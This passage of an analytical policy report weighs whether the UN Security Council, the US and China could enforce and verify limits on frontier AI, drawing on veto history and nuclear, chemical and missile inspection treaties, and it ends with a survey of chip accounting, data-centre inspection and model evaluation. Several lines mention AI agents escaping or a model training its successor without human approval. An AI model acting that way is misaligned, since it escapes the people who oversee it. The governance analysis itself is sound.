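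Stalin's determination is probably the best single explanation. His government also objected to international ownership and early inspection, so removing the penalties would have left most of the disagreement in place. But the veto dispute gave Moscow an easy objection and drew attention away from the inspections.

The order in which the two sides made concessions would matter for AI too. If the United States offered to limit its computing power only after inspectors had finished counting China's chips, Chinese officials would see the same problem that Soviet officials saw in 1946. But unlike the Soviet Union, which had no bomb at the time, China already has frontier laboratories, so it would have something of its own to trade.

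### Weapons rules and inquiries since 2004

The permanent members have sometimes agreed on binding rules for dangerous technology. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. It imposed duties like those in the weapons treaties on states that had never joined them.

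An AI resolution based on Resolution 1540 could require every government to outlaw the use of AI to build biological weapons, as Dario Amodei had suggested, and to protect the most capable models from theft. But Resolution 1540 did not create an inspectorate. Governments report on their own laws to a committee of the Council, which cannot search laboratories.

The Council's inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria was more intrusive. In August 2015 all fifteen members agreed to create it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a resolution to extend the inquiry. Two days later the investigators issued a report blaming the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed two more resolutions to extend the inquiry,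 the last on 17 November, and the inquiry then closed.

Russia similarly used its veto to end the work of the experts who had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to extend the experts' mandate, China abstained and Russia voted against. The experts had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions are still legally in force, but the experts stopped work at the end of April.

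The two measures that ended in a veto had outsiders, the Syria investigators and the North Korea experts, publish findings about a particular government that had an ally among the permanent members. In the North Korean case, some of the findings also concerned that ally. Resolution 1540 accused no government and left enforcement to each state. Neither the danger nor the first vote explains the different outcomes, because all three measures concerned weapons of mass destruction and began with the permanent members' agreement.

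These two bodies were easy to close because their mandates ran out unless the Council renewed them, so Russia needed only one vote to end each one. To close a body with no expiry date, the Council must pass a resolution, which any other permanent member can veto. An AI monitoring body would therefore be much safer with an open-ended mandate. Washington and Beijing know this too, and would probably ask for an expiry date as a condition of creating it.

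### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council has held five formal meetings and two informal ones on AI since July 2023, counting a wider debate on technology in November 2026. At an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal, members listen to outside speakers and take no decisions. The first five entries in the table come from Security Council Report.

| Date | Type of meeting | Convened by | Resolution |
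|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Briefing | United Kingdom | None |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula, on hate speech and false information | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | None |
| December 2024 | Briefing | United States | None |
| April 2025 | Arria-formula | Greece, with France, South Korea and others | None |
| September 2025 | Open debate | South Korea | None |
| September 2026 | Ministerial briefing on frontier AI risk | France | None reported |
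| November 2026 | Open debate on conflict resolution and new technology | Latvia | None reported |

The Council's presidency changes every month, and the country that holds it can choose a subject for a special meeting, so AI comes up when an interested government takes the chair. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, was due to chair the November debate, which also covered drones and the use of technology in mediation and peacekeeping, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). According to Xinhua, António Guterres told the meeting that the Council had a "special duty" to stop technological competition from destabilising peace. He also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility; the top two, the United States and China, both hold a veto.

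The closest the Council has come to a common position is a presidential statement it issued on 21 October 2024, during a meeting on scientific developments in general. Such statements require the agreement of all fifteen members but do not bind states. According to Security Council Report, the statement shows that even the permanent members agree that technology deserves more systematic attention. Switzerland and others had also wanted regular analysis from the Secretary-General, but they did not get it.

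Russia has been the most openly doubtful of the five permanent members about discussing AI in the Security Council. It has questioned how AI as a general theme fits the Council's mandate, and it says the General Assembly should be the main forum for cyber threats. The United States objects to what such meetings might lead to, but it still spoke at France's meeting in September 2026.

The Council's handling of cyberattacks suggests how it might treat an AI incident. In February 2020, Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack on its government offices, courts and media. Members discussed the attack behind closed doors under "any other business" and took no decision. Afterwards the United States, Britain and Estonia publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

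Security Council Report observed that governments that complain to the Council about cyberattacks seldom call them a threat to the peace, the finding that would allow the Council to impose sanctions. One reason may be that it is hard to prove who was responsible, which would be no easier with AI agents.

### Ways round the veto

The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in November 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures against a threat to the peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no one can veto the call because the vote is procedural. Eleven members voted to call a session on Ukraine in February 2022, with Russia opposed. A few days later, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw its troops, but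 Russia continued the war.

Such recommendations work better when important suppliers already want to follow them. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended that states stop selling arms, oil and other strategic goods to China, whose soldiers were fighting UN forces in Korea. The United States and several allies had already restricted this trade, and the resolution made it easier for other governments to do the same. The Assembly could also recommend an embargo on AI chips, but a state that kept selling them would not break any UN rule.

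Since April 2022, a veto has also led to a debate in the General Assembly, under a rule that Liechtenstein proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote. The Assembly's president must call the debate within ten working days of the veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The country that cast the veto gets an early place on the list of speakers, but it doesn't have to explain itself, and the veto stands. The Assembly held such a debate in April 2024 after Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the UN's North Korea experts, but the mandate still lapsed. A debate over an AI veto would probably embarrass China more than the current American administration, because China publicly supports the UN.

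Treaty members can do more if the treaty lets them act themselves. After Russia closed the Syria inquiry, the OPCW's members voted in June 2018, by 82 to 24, to let the organisation's staff identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. The new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed both steps but could not veto them. The penalty was light, though, and the Syrian government stayed in power for more than three years afterwards.

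Governments can also monitor sanctions without a treaty. In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up a team to replace the UN's North Korea experts. The team can publish evidence, but Russia and China do not take part, so its reports carry less weight with governments that distrust Washington.

The original text of an AI treaty could let its members vote among themselves to investigate a suspected violation, publish the result and deny the offender chips, cloud services or access to their markets. This might work well against a middle-sized country that needed those things, but much less well against the United States or China.

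Another approach is to let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. When the Council endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015, it agreed to lift its sanctions subject to a procedure called snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The following month only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned. China and Russia called the move invalid and said they would not recognise the sanctions.

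Snapback comes closest to solving the veto problem, because the permanent members agree to the penalty before they know who will break the rules. But the snapback clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal still needed their consent, and the penalty applied to Iran rather than to any of them. The United States and China might accept such a clause for AI projects in other countries. To cover their own laboratories, each would have to let the other start a sanctions process that the accused country could not stop, and neither has ever accepted UN sanctions on those terms.

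Some useful work can bypass the Council. States have set up a UN directory of officials to contact about serious cyber incidents, and 121 states had named someone by January 2026, according to Security Council Report. States could use the same directory to warn each other about escaped AI agents with little extra effort. Security Council Report also recommends an informal expert group on technology to help Council members prepare, which would need far less agreement than a resolution.

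### Choosing the next Secretary-General

The veto also affects who leads the UN's work on AI. Under Article 97 of the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, so any permanent member can veto a candidate. The Council had not agreed on Guterres's successor by 4 December, less than a month before he leaves office, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

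Council members test support for the candidates in secret straw polls, marking each name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which show whether a candidate faces a likely veto but not whose it is. Guterres needed six polls in 2016, according to Malay Mail's *More than a secretary, less than a general* (2026). ABC News reported these results for four candidates in the tenth poll of the present race, on 30 November.

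| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

A candidate for Secretary-General needs at least nine votes in the Security Council, with no permanent member voting against. Grynspan has had enough votes but not the consent of all the permanent members. Nusseibeh was one vote short and also faced one likely veto.

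The next Secretary-General has not been chosen, so their views on AI are unknown, but two of the candidates have some record on the subject. Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, called on countries in April 2025 to build a global AI framework together. That is close to Guterres's position and hard to reconcile with the American one. Nusseibeh was the Emirati ambassador when her country co-hosted the Council's informal AI meeting in December 2023. Grossi runs the IAEA, the inspectorate that supporters of an AI agency cite most often, but more permanent members opposed him than opposed any other candidate in the table.

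The Council's division over the candidates for secretary-general does not seem to be about AI. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports public criticism on other grounds. Some Republican lawmakers want a veto of Grynspan over her alleged views on abortion, and human rights groups have criticised Nusseibeh over accusations that her country supports a militia in Sudan. The ballots are secret, so an objection about AI could be among the reasons, but there is no sign of one.

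Diplomats have speculated that a senior UN official could act as caretaker if the deadlock lasts into January. In an earlier deadlock, in 1950, the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, and the Assembly extended his appointment by three years without the Council's recommendation. A caretaker could keep the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue running, but would have less standing to press governments for the framework Guterres wanted within a year.

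Article 99 of the Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace, and the permanent members cannot take that power away. Guterres invoked it over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire there. The next Secretary-General could use the article to put an AI emergency before the Council within hours, but any permanent member could then veto a resolution to act on it.

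## Whether the two powers accept binding inspection: the record with weapons treaties

The Security Council can punish a secret violation only after someone has found it, which usually takes inspectors. The United States and China have both let foreign inspectors into sites on their territory, under treaties they were free to refuse. This contradicts the claim, made by some people, that great powers never accept binding oversight of any kind. If that claim were true, there would be little point in designing inspections for frontier AI. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made the narrower claim in The Diplomat in July 2016 that no permanent member of the Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or national security.

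### Nuclear safeguards

The NPT obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. IAEA inspectors count the material, check it against the operator's records, and leave cameras and seals behind. An additional protocol gives them wider access, including to some places the government has not declared as nuclear sites. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025, and 144 also had the protocol. The UN (2025) reported that the agency carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities in 2024.

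The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections, as IAEA adviser von Baeckmann noted. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors, so President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection as well. The United States signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in 1977 to encourage other countries to join the treaty, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

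Under this agreement, Washington lists the sites that inspectors may choose from, leaving out any with "direct national security significance", and can remove others as it sees fit. The list has close to 300 facilities, according to NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, and the IAEA has inspected about 20 of them since 1980. China also chooses which sites to offer. In 2020 the IAEA had three facilities under safeguards in China (a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant) and one storage site in the United States, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project.

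The small numbers are partly the IAEA's choice, because its budget is tight and it learns little by counting civilian uranium in a country that may legally build bombs. The IAEA concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five countries stayed in peaceful use in 2024, but this finding does not cover their weapons plants.

Even full safeguards do not guarantee inspectors access. Iran, a non-nuclear member, restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran the following January that without declarations and access, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Iran replied that the attacks and the threat of further attacks had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

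### Chemical plants and foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. The OPCW makes routine inspections of declared sites, including civilian factories whose products could be used to make weapons. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

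China has accepted routine inspection on a large scale. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, reports that the country had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, an average of about 18 a year. The Chinese government says no other member has received as many inspections in total. The government has an interest in advertising the figure, but the OPCW could easily contradict a false one.

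The United States has also let in inspectors, who watched it destroy its declared chemical weapons, a job it finished in July 2023. But Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* restricts inspections. The owner of a site can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then obtain a warrant. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies every team, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. A company that loses trade secrets can seek compensation from the US government.

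The Act's annual cap of 20 routine inspections of plants handling lower-risk chemicals repeats a limit in the treaty. The United States added the ban on sending samples abroad and the president's power, under the U.S. Code, to refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. A president who used this power to refuse a challenge inspection would violate the treaty, even though American law allows the refusal.

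No president has faced that choice. No member has requested a challenge inspection since 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have asked for other kinds of mission instead, including in Syria, Britain and Ukraine. A state that demanded a challenge inspection might have to reveal its intelligence, and it would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The accused state can also delay access to the suspect area for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

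Members still prefer milder steps. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used the same article of the convention to request a clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the Executive Council about the matter again in May. If an AI treaty relied on challenge inspections to find secret training runs, it could easily turn out that no government dared to request one. Routine inspections don't imply an accusation, which probably helps explain why China has accepted hundreds of them.

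### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, began negotiating a protocol to add them. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise that would require governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and let inspectors visit some of them.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that no change could make the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) acceptable. According to Rissanen's *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001), the United States was rejecting both the draft and any further attempt to negotiate such an agreement. The talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

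Mahley's main argument in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that inspections that work for chemical weapons cannot work for biological ones. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable factories, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could make a weapon. He said the United States had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, and that the number kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might learn a drug company's production methods or the secrets of American defences against biological weapons.

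The point about numbers was strong. The point about secrets was more self-interested, though the secrets were real. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small germ factory built from commercial parts. The government said the work was defensive and legal, but inspectors would have asked awkward questions about it.

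Industry positions help explain why Washington accepted inspections for chemical weapons but rejected them for biological weapons. American chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules and backed the chemical weapons treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. American drug companies opposed routine visits to their laboratories.

Demands from other delegations were also an obstacle. Mahley complained that one delegation wanted to delete the protection for commercial secrets, and that there were calls to abolish export controls on biological goods once the protocol took effect. The negotiations might have failed even without his speech.

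China's State Council Information Office still calls for a binding protocol on biological weapons with "an effective verification mechanism". China risks little by doing so while the United States opposes one. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. That system would use AI to monitor biology without opening American AI laboratories to inspection.

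### A test-ban network without a treaty in force

The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, will take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them have not, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Its monitoring network works anyway. More than 300 stations and laboratories monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves, or sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Both powers host stations, and China reports that one in Kunming, which detects low-frequency sound, was certified in August 2025.

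A government can host such a station without letting foreigners near a weapons laboratory. The treaty also allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but none can happen until the treaty takes effect. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the network said it had recorded two tremors on the day of the alleged test, both too small for it to identify the cause. Inspectors had no right to visit the site to look for more evidence.

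### Missile inspections between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is the clearest evidence that great powers can accept oversight. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had resisted early foreign inspection during the dispute over the Baruch Plan, but under the INF Treaty it accepted foreign inspectors at its missile bases.

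For thirteen years each side could make short-notice inspections at bases and former bases, with 20 allowed a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Each side could therefore make 185 of these inspections, on top of the visits to check the initial declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed. Inspectors had to give only 16 hours' notice of their arrival and didn't have to name the site until they had landed. The host then had nine hours to get them there.

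Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and the Soviets watched one in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still assembled a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans X-rayed a section of the canisters leaving the plant. This let them tell the two missiles apart without seeing the whole design.

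By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Neither side could veto a properly requested inspection. The American government had proposed very broad rights to visit suspect sites, but scaled them back in 1987 after Moscow showed that it might agree, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet visitors either.

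The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, but the treaty's ban on missiles continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. The Chinese government blames "a certain country" for undermining arms control by withdrawing.

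China has never accepted comparable inspection of its nuclear forces. In its 2025 white paper, China says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. A rival cannot check intentions by counting them, as it can with missiles. Inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times but have never visited a Chinese missile base under a treaty like the INF.

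### Consent in Beijing and in the US Senate

The best-known case in which China refused to accept an international decision was over the South China Sea. The Philippines brought the case against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. The convention requires its members to accept arbitration of many disputes but lets them exclude some subjects. China had excluded several in 2006, including sea boundaries and military activities.

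The arbitrators decided that many of the Philippine claims fell outside those exclusions. On 12 July 2016 they ruled that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over resources in most of the sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling null and void. The United States had likewise walked out of Nicaragua's case at the International Court of Justice in 1985, after the judges decided they could hear it.

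In both cases, a great power had consented to a general procedure and then objected when outsiders decided how far its consent went. An AI treaty with a national security exemption would be open to the same dispute, because someone would have to decide whether a data centre is exempt. However, the 2016 ruling concerned territory and resources that China considers its own, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to routine visits to industrial sites.

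In the United States, the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it.

| Treaty | Year of vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1988 | 93 | 5 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74 | 26 | Approved, with 28 conditions |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48 | 51 | Rejected |
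| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 2010 | 71 | 26 | Approved |

The three treaties that the Senate approved all allowed foreign inspection on American soil, so inspection alone does not prevent approval. But each treaty needed many votes from both parties. The incoming Democratic majority will have far fewer than the 67 seats needed to approve a treaty alone, and a future president of either party would also need votes from the other.

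A president can make some international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But under a 1961 arms control law, a commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way needs either a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would argue about whether a frontier AI model counts as an armament. An ordinary act of Congress might be easier to pass than a treaty, and a domestic law would be needed to bind companies in any case.

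China's legislature rarely obstructs its leaders, so ratification there depends mostly on what the leaders want. They have left the test-ban treaty unratified for thirty years. Many analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first, in which case the Senate's refusal has also held up China's ratification.

### The terms the powers accepted

Inspection seems to have been easier to accept when rivals had equal duties, the weapons were ones a country could do without, unrelated secrets were protected, and the most sensitive sites were exempt.

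| Case | Equal duties for the powers and others | Could the powers afford to give up what the treaty banned? | Protection for secrets | Exempt from inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | No | They gave up nothing | The host chooses the sites | Military sites in the five nuclear powers |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Hosts can cover equipment | None in the treaty; any site under US law |
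| Biological protocol (rejected) | Yes | Yes, but Washington feared for its biodefence | Too weak for Washington | Too little for Washington |
| Test ban (not in force) | Yes | The Senate doubted it | Sensors stay outside laboratories | All sites, for now |
| INF missiles | Yes, between the two parties | Yes | Checks limited to missiles and their sites | Other weapons |

The weapons given up under these treaties were ones the governments could do without, but not all of them were obsolete. Chemical weapons were losing their value before the treaty, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock. But the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II were modern missiles. The two governments could give them up because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

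No single condition was enough. The biological protocol would have treated all its members alike, but Washington thought it would protect secrets poorly and catch few cheats. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the underlying problem in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but the more they see, the more they can tell their own government about how to defeat the country they are inspecting. States agree only when some level of access is enough to detect cheating without revealing too much about how to defeat them.

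### Whether frontier AI meets these terms

Both countries have frontier laboratories to inspect, so a treaty could place equal duties on them despite the American lead in computing power. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States because it had more to begin with, but each side could inspect the other on the same terms.

The value of AI is a much greater difficulty. Trump and Xi each expect it to make their country richer and stronger, and neither has a substitute for it. Asking them to ban frontier AI would be like asking them to give up all their nuclear weapons. They could more easily give up a specific practice, such as letting a model train its successor without human approval, if their companies could prosper without it.

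Secrets are also harder to protect than they were during missile inspections at Votkinsk, because a thief could carry a frontier model's weights out of the building on a few hard drives. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host facing a challenge inspection remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. Chemical inspectors can still take a sample from a pipe under those restrictions, but AI inspectors could do little except count the computers if they were switched off. The two powers would need ways to check what a computer does without exposing the model it holds.

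Exemptions for military work are easy to write and could make the treaty nearly useless. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An exemption for any laboratory that does military work might cover all four companies. A narrower exemption, for separate military data centres only, would let a government move its riskiest training there.

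In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control agreements are least likely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both the armed forces and the economy depend on it. Inspectors then need close access to distinguish the uses, but that dependence makes such access dangerous to allow. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, and armies and businesses increasingly depend on it.

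Private ownership is less of a barrier to inspection than it looks. Most of the sites that OPCW inspectors visit today belong to industry, and American law already has procedures for warrants and compensation. Chemical companies' support for the chemical weapons treaty suggests that AI companies' attitude could matter a great deal in the Senate. Several AI companies have asked for independent domestic audits. They might be less willing to accept Chinese inspectors, although a treaty could let a government reject individual inspectors, as the chemical weapons treaty does.

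On this record, Washington and Beijing would probably soon accept, at most, routine visits to civilian data centres that they had chosen themselves. The visits would give inspectors experience and get the two governments used to inspection. But they would offer little protection against a secret project, just as counting uranium at an American storage site reveals nothing about American bombs.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

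In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Scholars have since argued about whether nuclear history can guide AI governance.

Mauricio Baker defended the comparison in a 2023 paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He thought the problems of checking compliance could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed, for AI systems trained on thousands of specialised chips. That would take preparation, especially developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing private information, and some limited inspections before a crisis. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs. Both arguments depend on chips being scarce,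 physical and hard to make, as enriched uranium is.

Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, rejected the IAEA model in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023. The agency's system relies on accounting for nuclear material, while people can copy and spread software. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, also argued that month that the nuclear model would not work for AI, which is much harder to define and measure than uranium. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, objected in 2018 to treating AI as a weapon at all. He compared it to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed warfare but were never likely to be banned.

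These critics are right about finished models, because no inspector can count the copies once a developer has published the weights. Their objection is weaker for training frontier models, which still takes huge numbers of chips, but it will become stronger if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer. Horowitz's comparison is a good argument against controlling AI in general, but governments do inspect particular uses of general technologies, including chemical plants.

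The INF Treaty is closer than the IAEA to what two rivals with frontier laboratories would need, so people who want an IAEA for AI may also have chosen the wrong nuclear precedent. A similar treaty for AI would send American and Chinese inspectors to each other's data centres to check that neither country was using a dangerous practice both had given up. Other countries would have no part in the inspections unless the two powers let an international body join them.

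## Whether limits on frontier AI could be verified, and whether rivals would keep them

The American inspectors at Votkinsk could X-ray a canister to identify the missile inside, but racks of AI chips look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Inspectors of an AI agreement would therefore need records, measurements and informants as well as access to buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, concludes that inspectors would have to check both that a state's declared activities are what it says they are and that it has no large undeclared computing sites.

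### What inspectors could observe under each rule

An agreement could limit the computing power that goes into training a model, require tests before release, require incident reports, or forbid particular uses.

| Rule | What an inspector could observe | What a state could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Numbers of chips, electricity use, records of training runs | Undeclared sites, or one large run split into several small ones |
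| Tests before release | The test results, and the model itself if the developer gives access | A more capable model that the developer uses only internally |
| Incident reports | The report, its date and the computer logs behind it | An incident that no outsider noticed |
| Ban on specified uses | Written procedures, exercises, software at the site | A change to the software after the inspectors leave |

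A limit on training compute is the easiest of these to check from outside, because a large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. But compute is an indirect measure of danger. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model stayed below a limit without anyone knowing whether the limit made the world safer.

Incident reports are easier to check when there is a victim. After the July attack, for example, inspectors could have compared Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's. If an agent escaped and harmed nobody, inspectors would depend on the laboratory's honesty.

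Bans on particular uses of AI often concern a state's most secret systems. If any government let them, inspectors could read its procedures for launching nuclear weapons and confirm that a person must give the order, but they could not easily prove that a computer had no influence on that person's decision.

### Counting chips, visiting data centres and talking to staff

Chip accounting would begin at the factory, where monitors could register each chip before following it to an approved data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and that only three companies make the fast memory these processors need. The chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known location would send it a coded challenge, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply would mean that the chip was nearby.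 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The main difficulty in verification is tracing the chips that companies have already bought. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million leading AI chips and matched 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these but might fail to account for roughly a million. China would also have to open its chip factories to monitors.

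Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now, since they need no new technology to count machines and read electricity meters. Undeclared sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sites with 10,000 H100s have conspicuous cooling equipment, but sites with 1,000 use the same kind of coolers as hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

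A government could also conceal a much larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could technically train a model on 100,000 H100s under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. Underwater microphones and drones might detect the maintenance work. A data centre in a mine would be easier to repair, and its builders could pass the construction off as mining.

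Inspectors need reliable records to learn what the chips at a known site have been doing. In one scheme that Ansari describes, each chip saves occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, with a digital fingerprint of each snapshot. The developer later hands over its account of the training run, and inspectors repeat a few short stretches on a computer that both sides trust. If their results don't match the snapshots, the account is false. Other proposals would put recording devices on the cables between chips, an approach that would work with existing hardware.

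Such records would give inspectors the most detail, but they are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to come into use. Each government would also fear a back door in any device its rival had helped design. Ansari suggests a realistic standard taken from nuclear inspections, that tampering should leave evidence, even if the equipment is not unbreakable.

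Model evaluation means testing whether a model can do something dangerous, such as planning a pandemic or breaking into a network. Government testers in Britain and the United States already do this by agreement with companies. Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence of danger, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions and the developer can go on training the model afterwards. Testers also need proof that the model they tested is the one the developer uses.

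A secret laboratory would need many skilled people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly simple to set up, but their success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were. A treaty could forbid governments from punishing whistleblowers, but a government with a secret laboratory would already be breaking the treaty and might ignore that rule too.

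| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Close to usable for new chips | Moderate, since it reveals where a country's computing power is | Chips sold before the register began |
| Data-centre inspection | Possible now | High, with foreigners on site | Undeclared sites |
| Hardware-based records | Years away | High, unless the devices conceal code and weights | Tampering and back doors |
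| Model evaluation | In use on a voluntary basis | High, since testers need the model | A passed test does not prove safety |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Low for machines, high for staff | Loyal or frightened employees |

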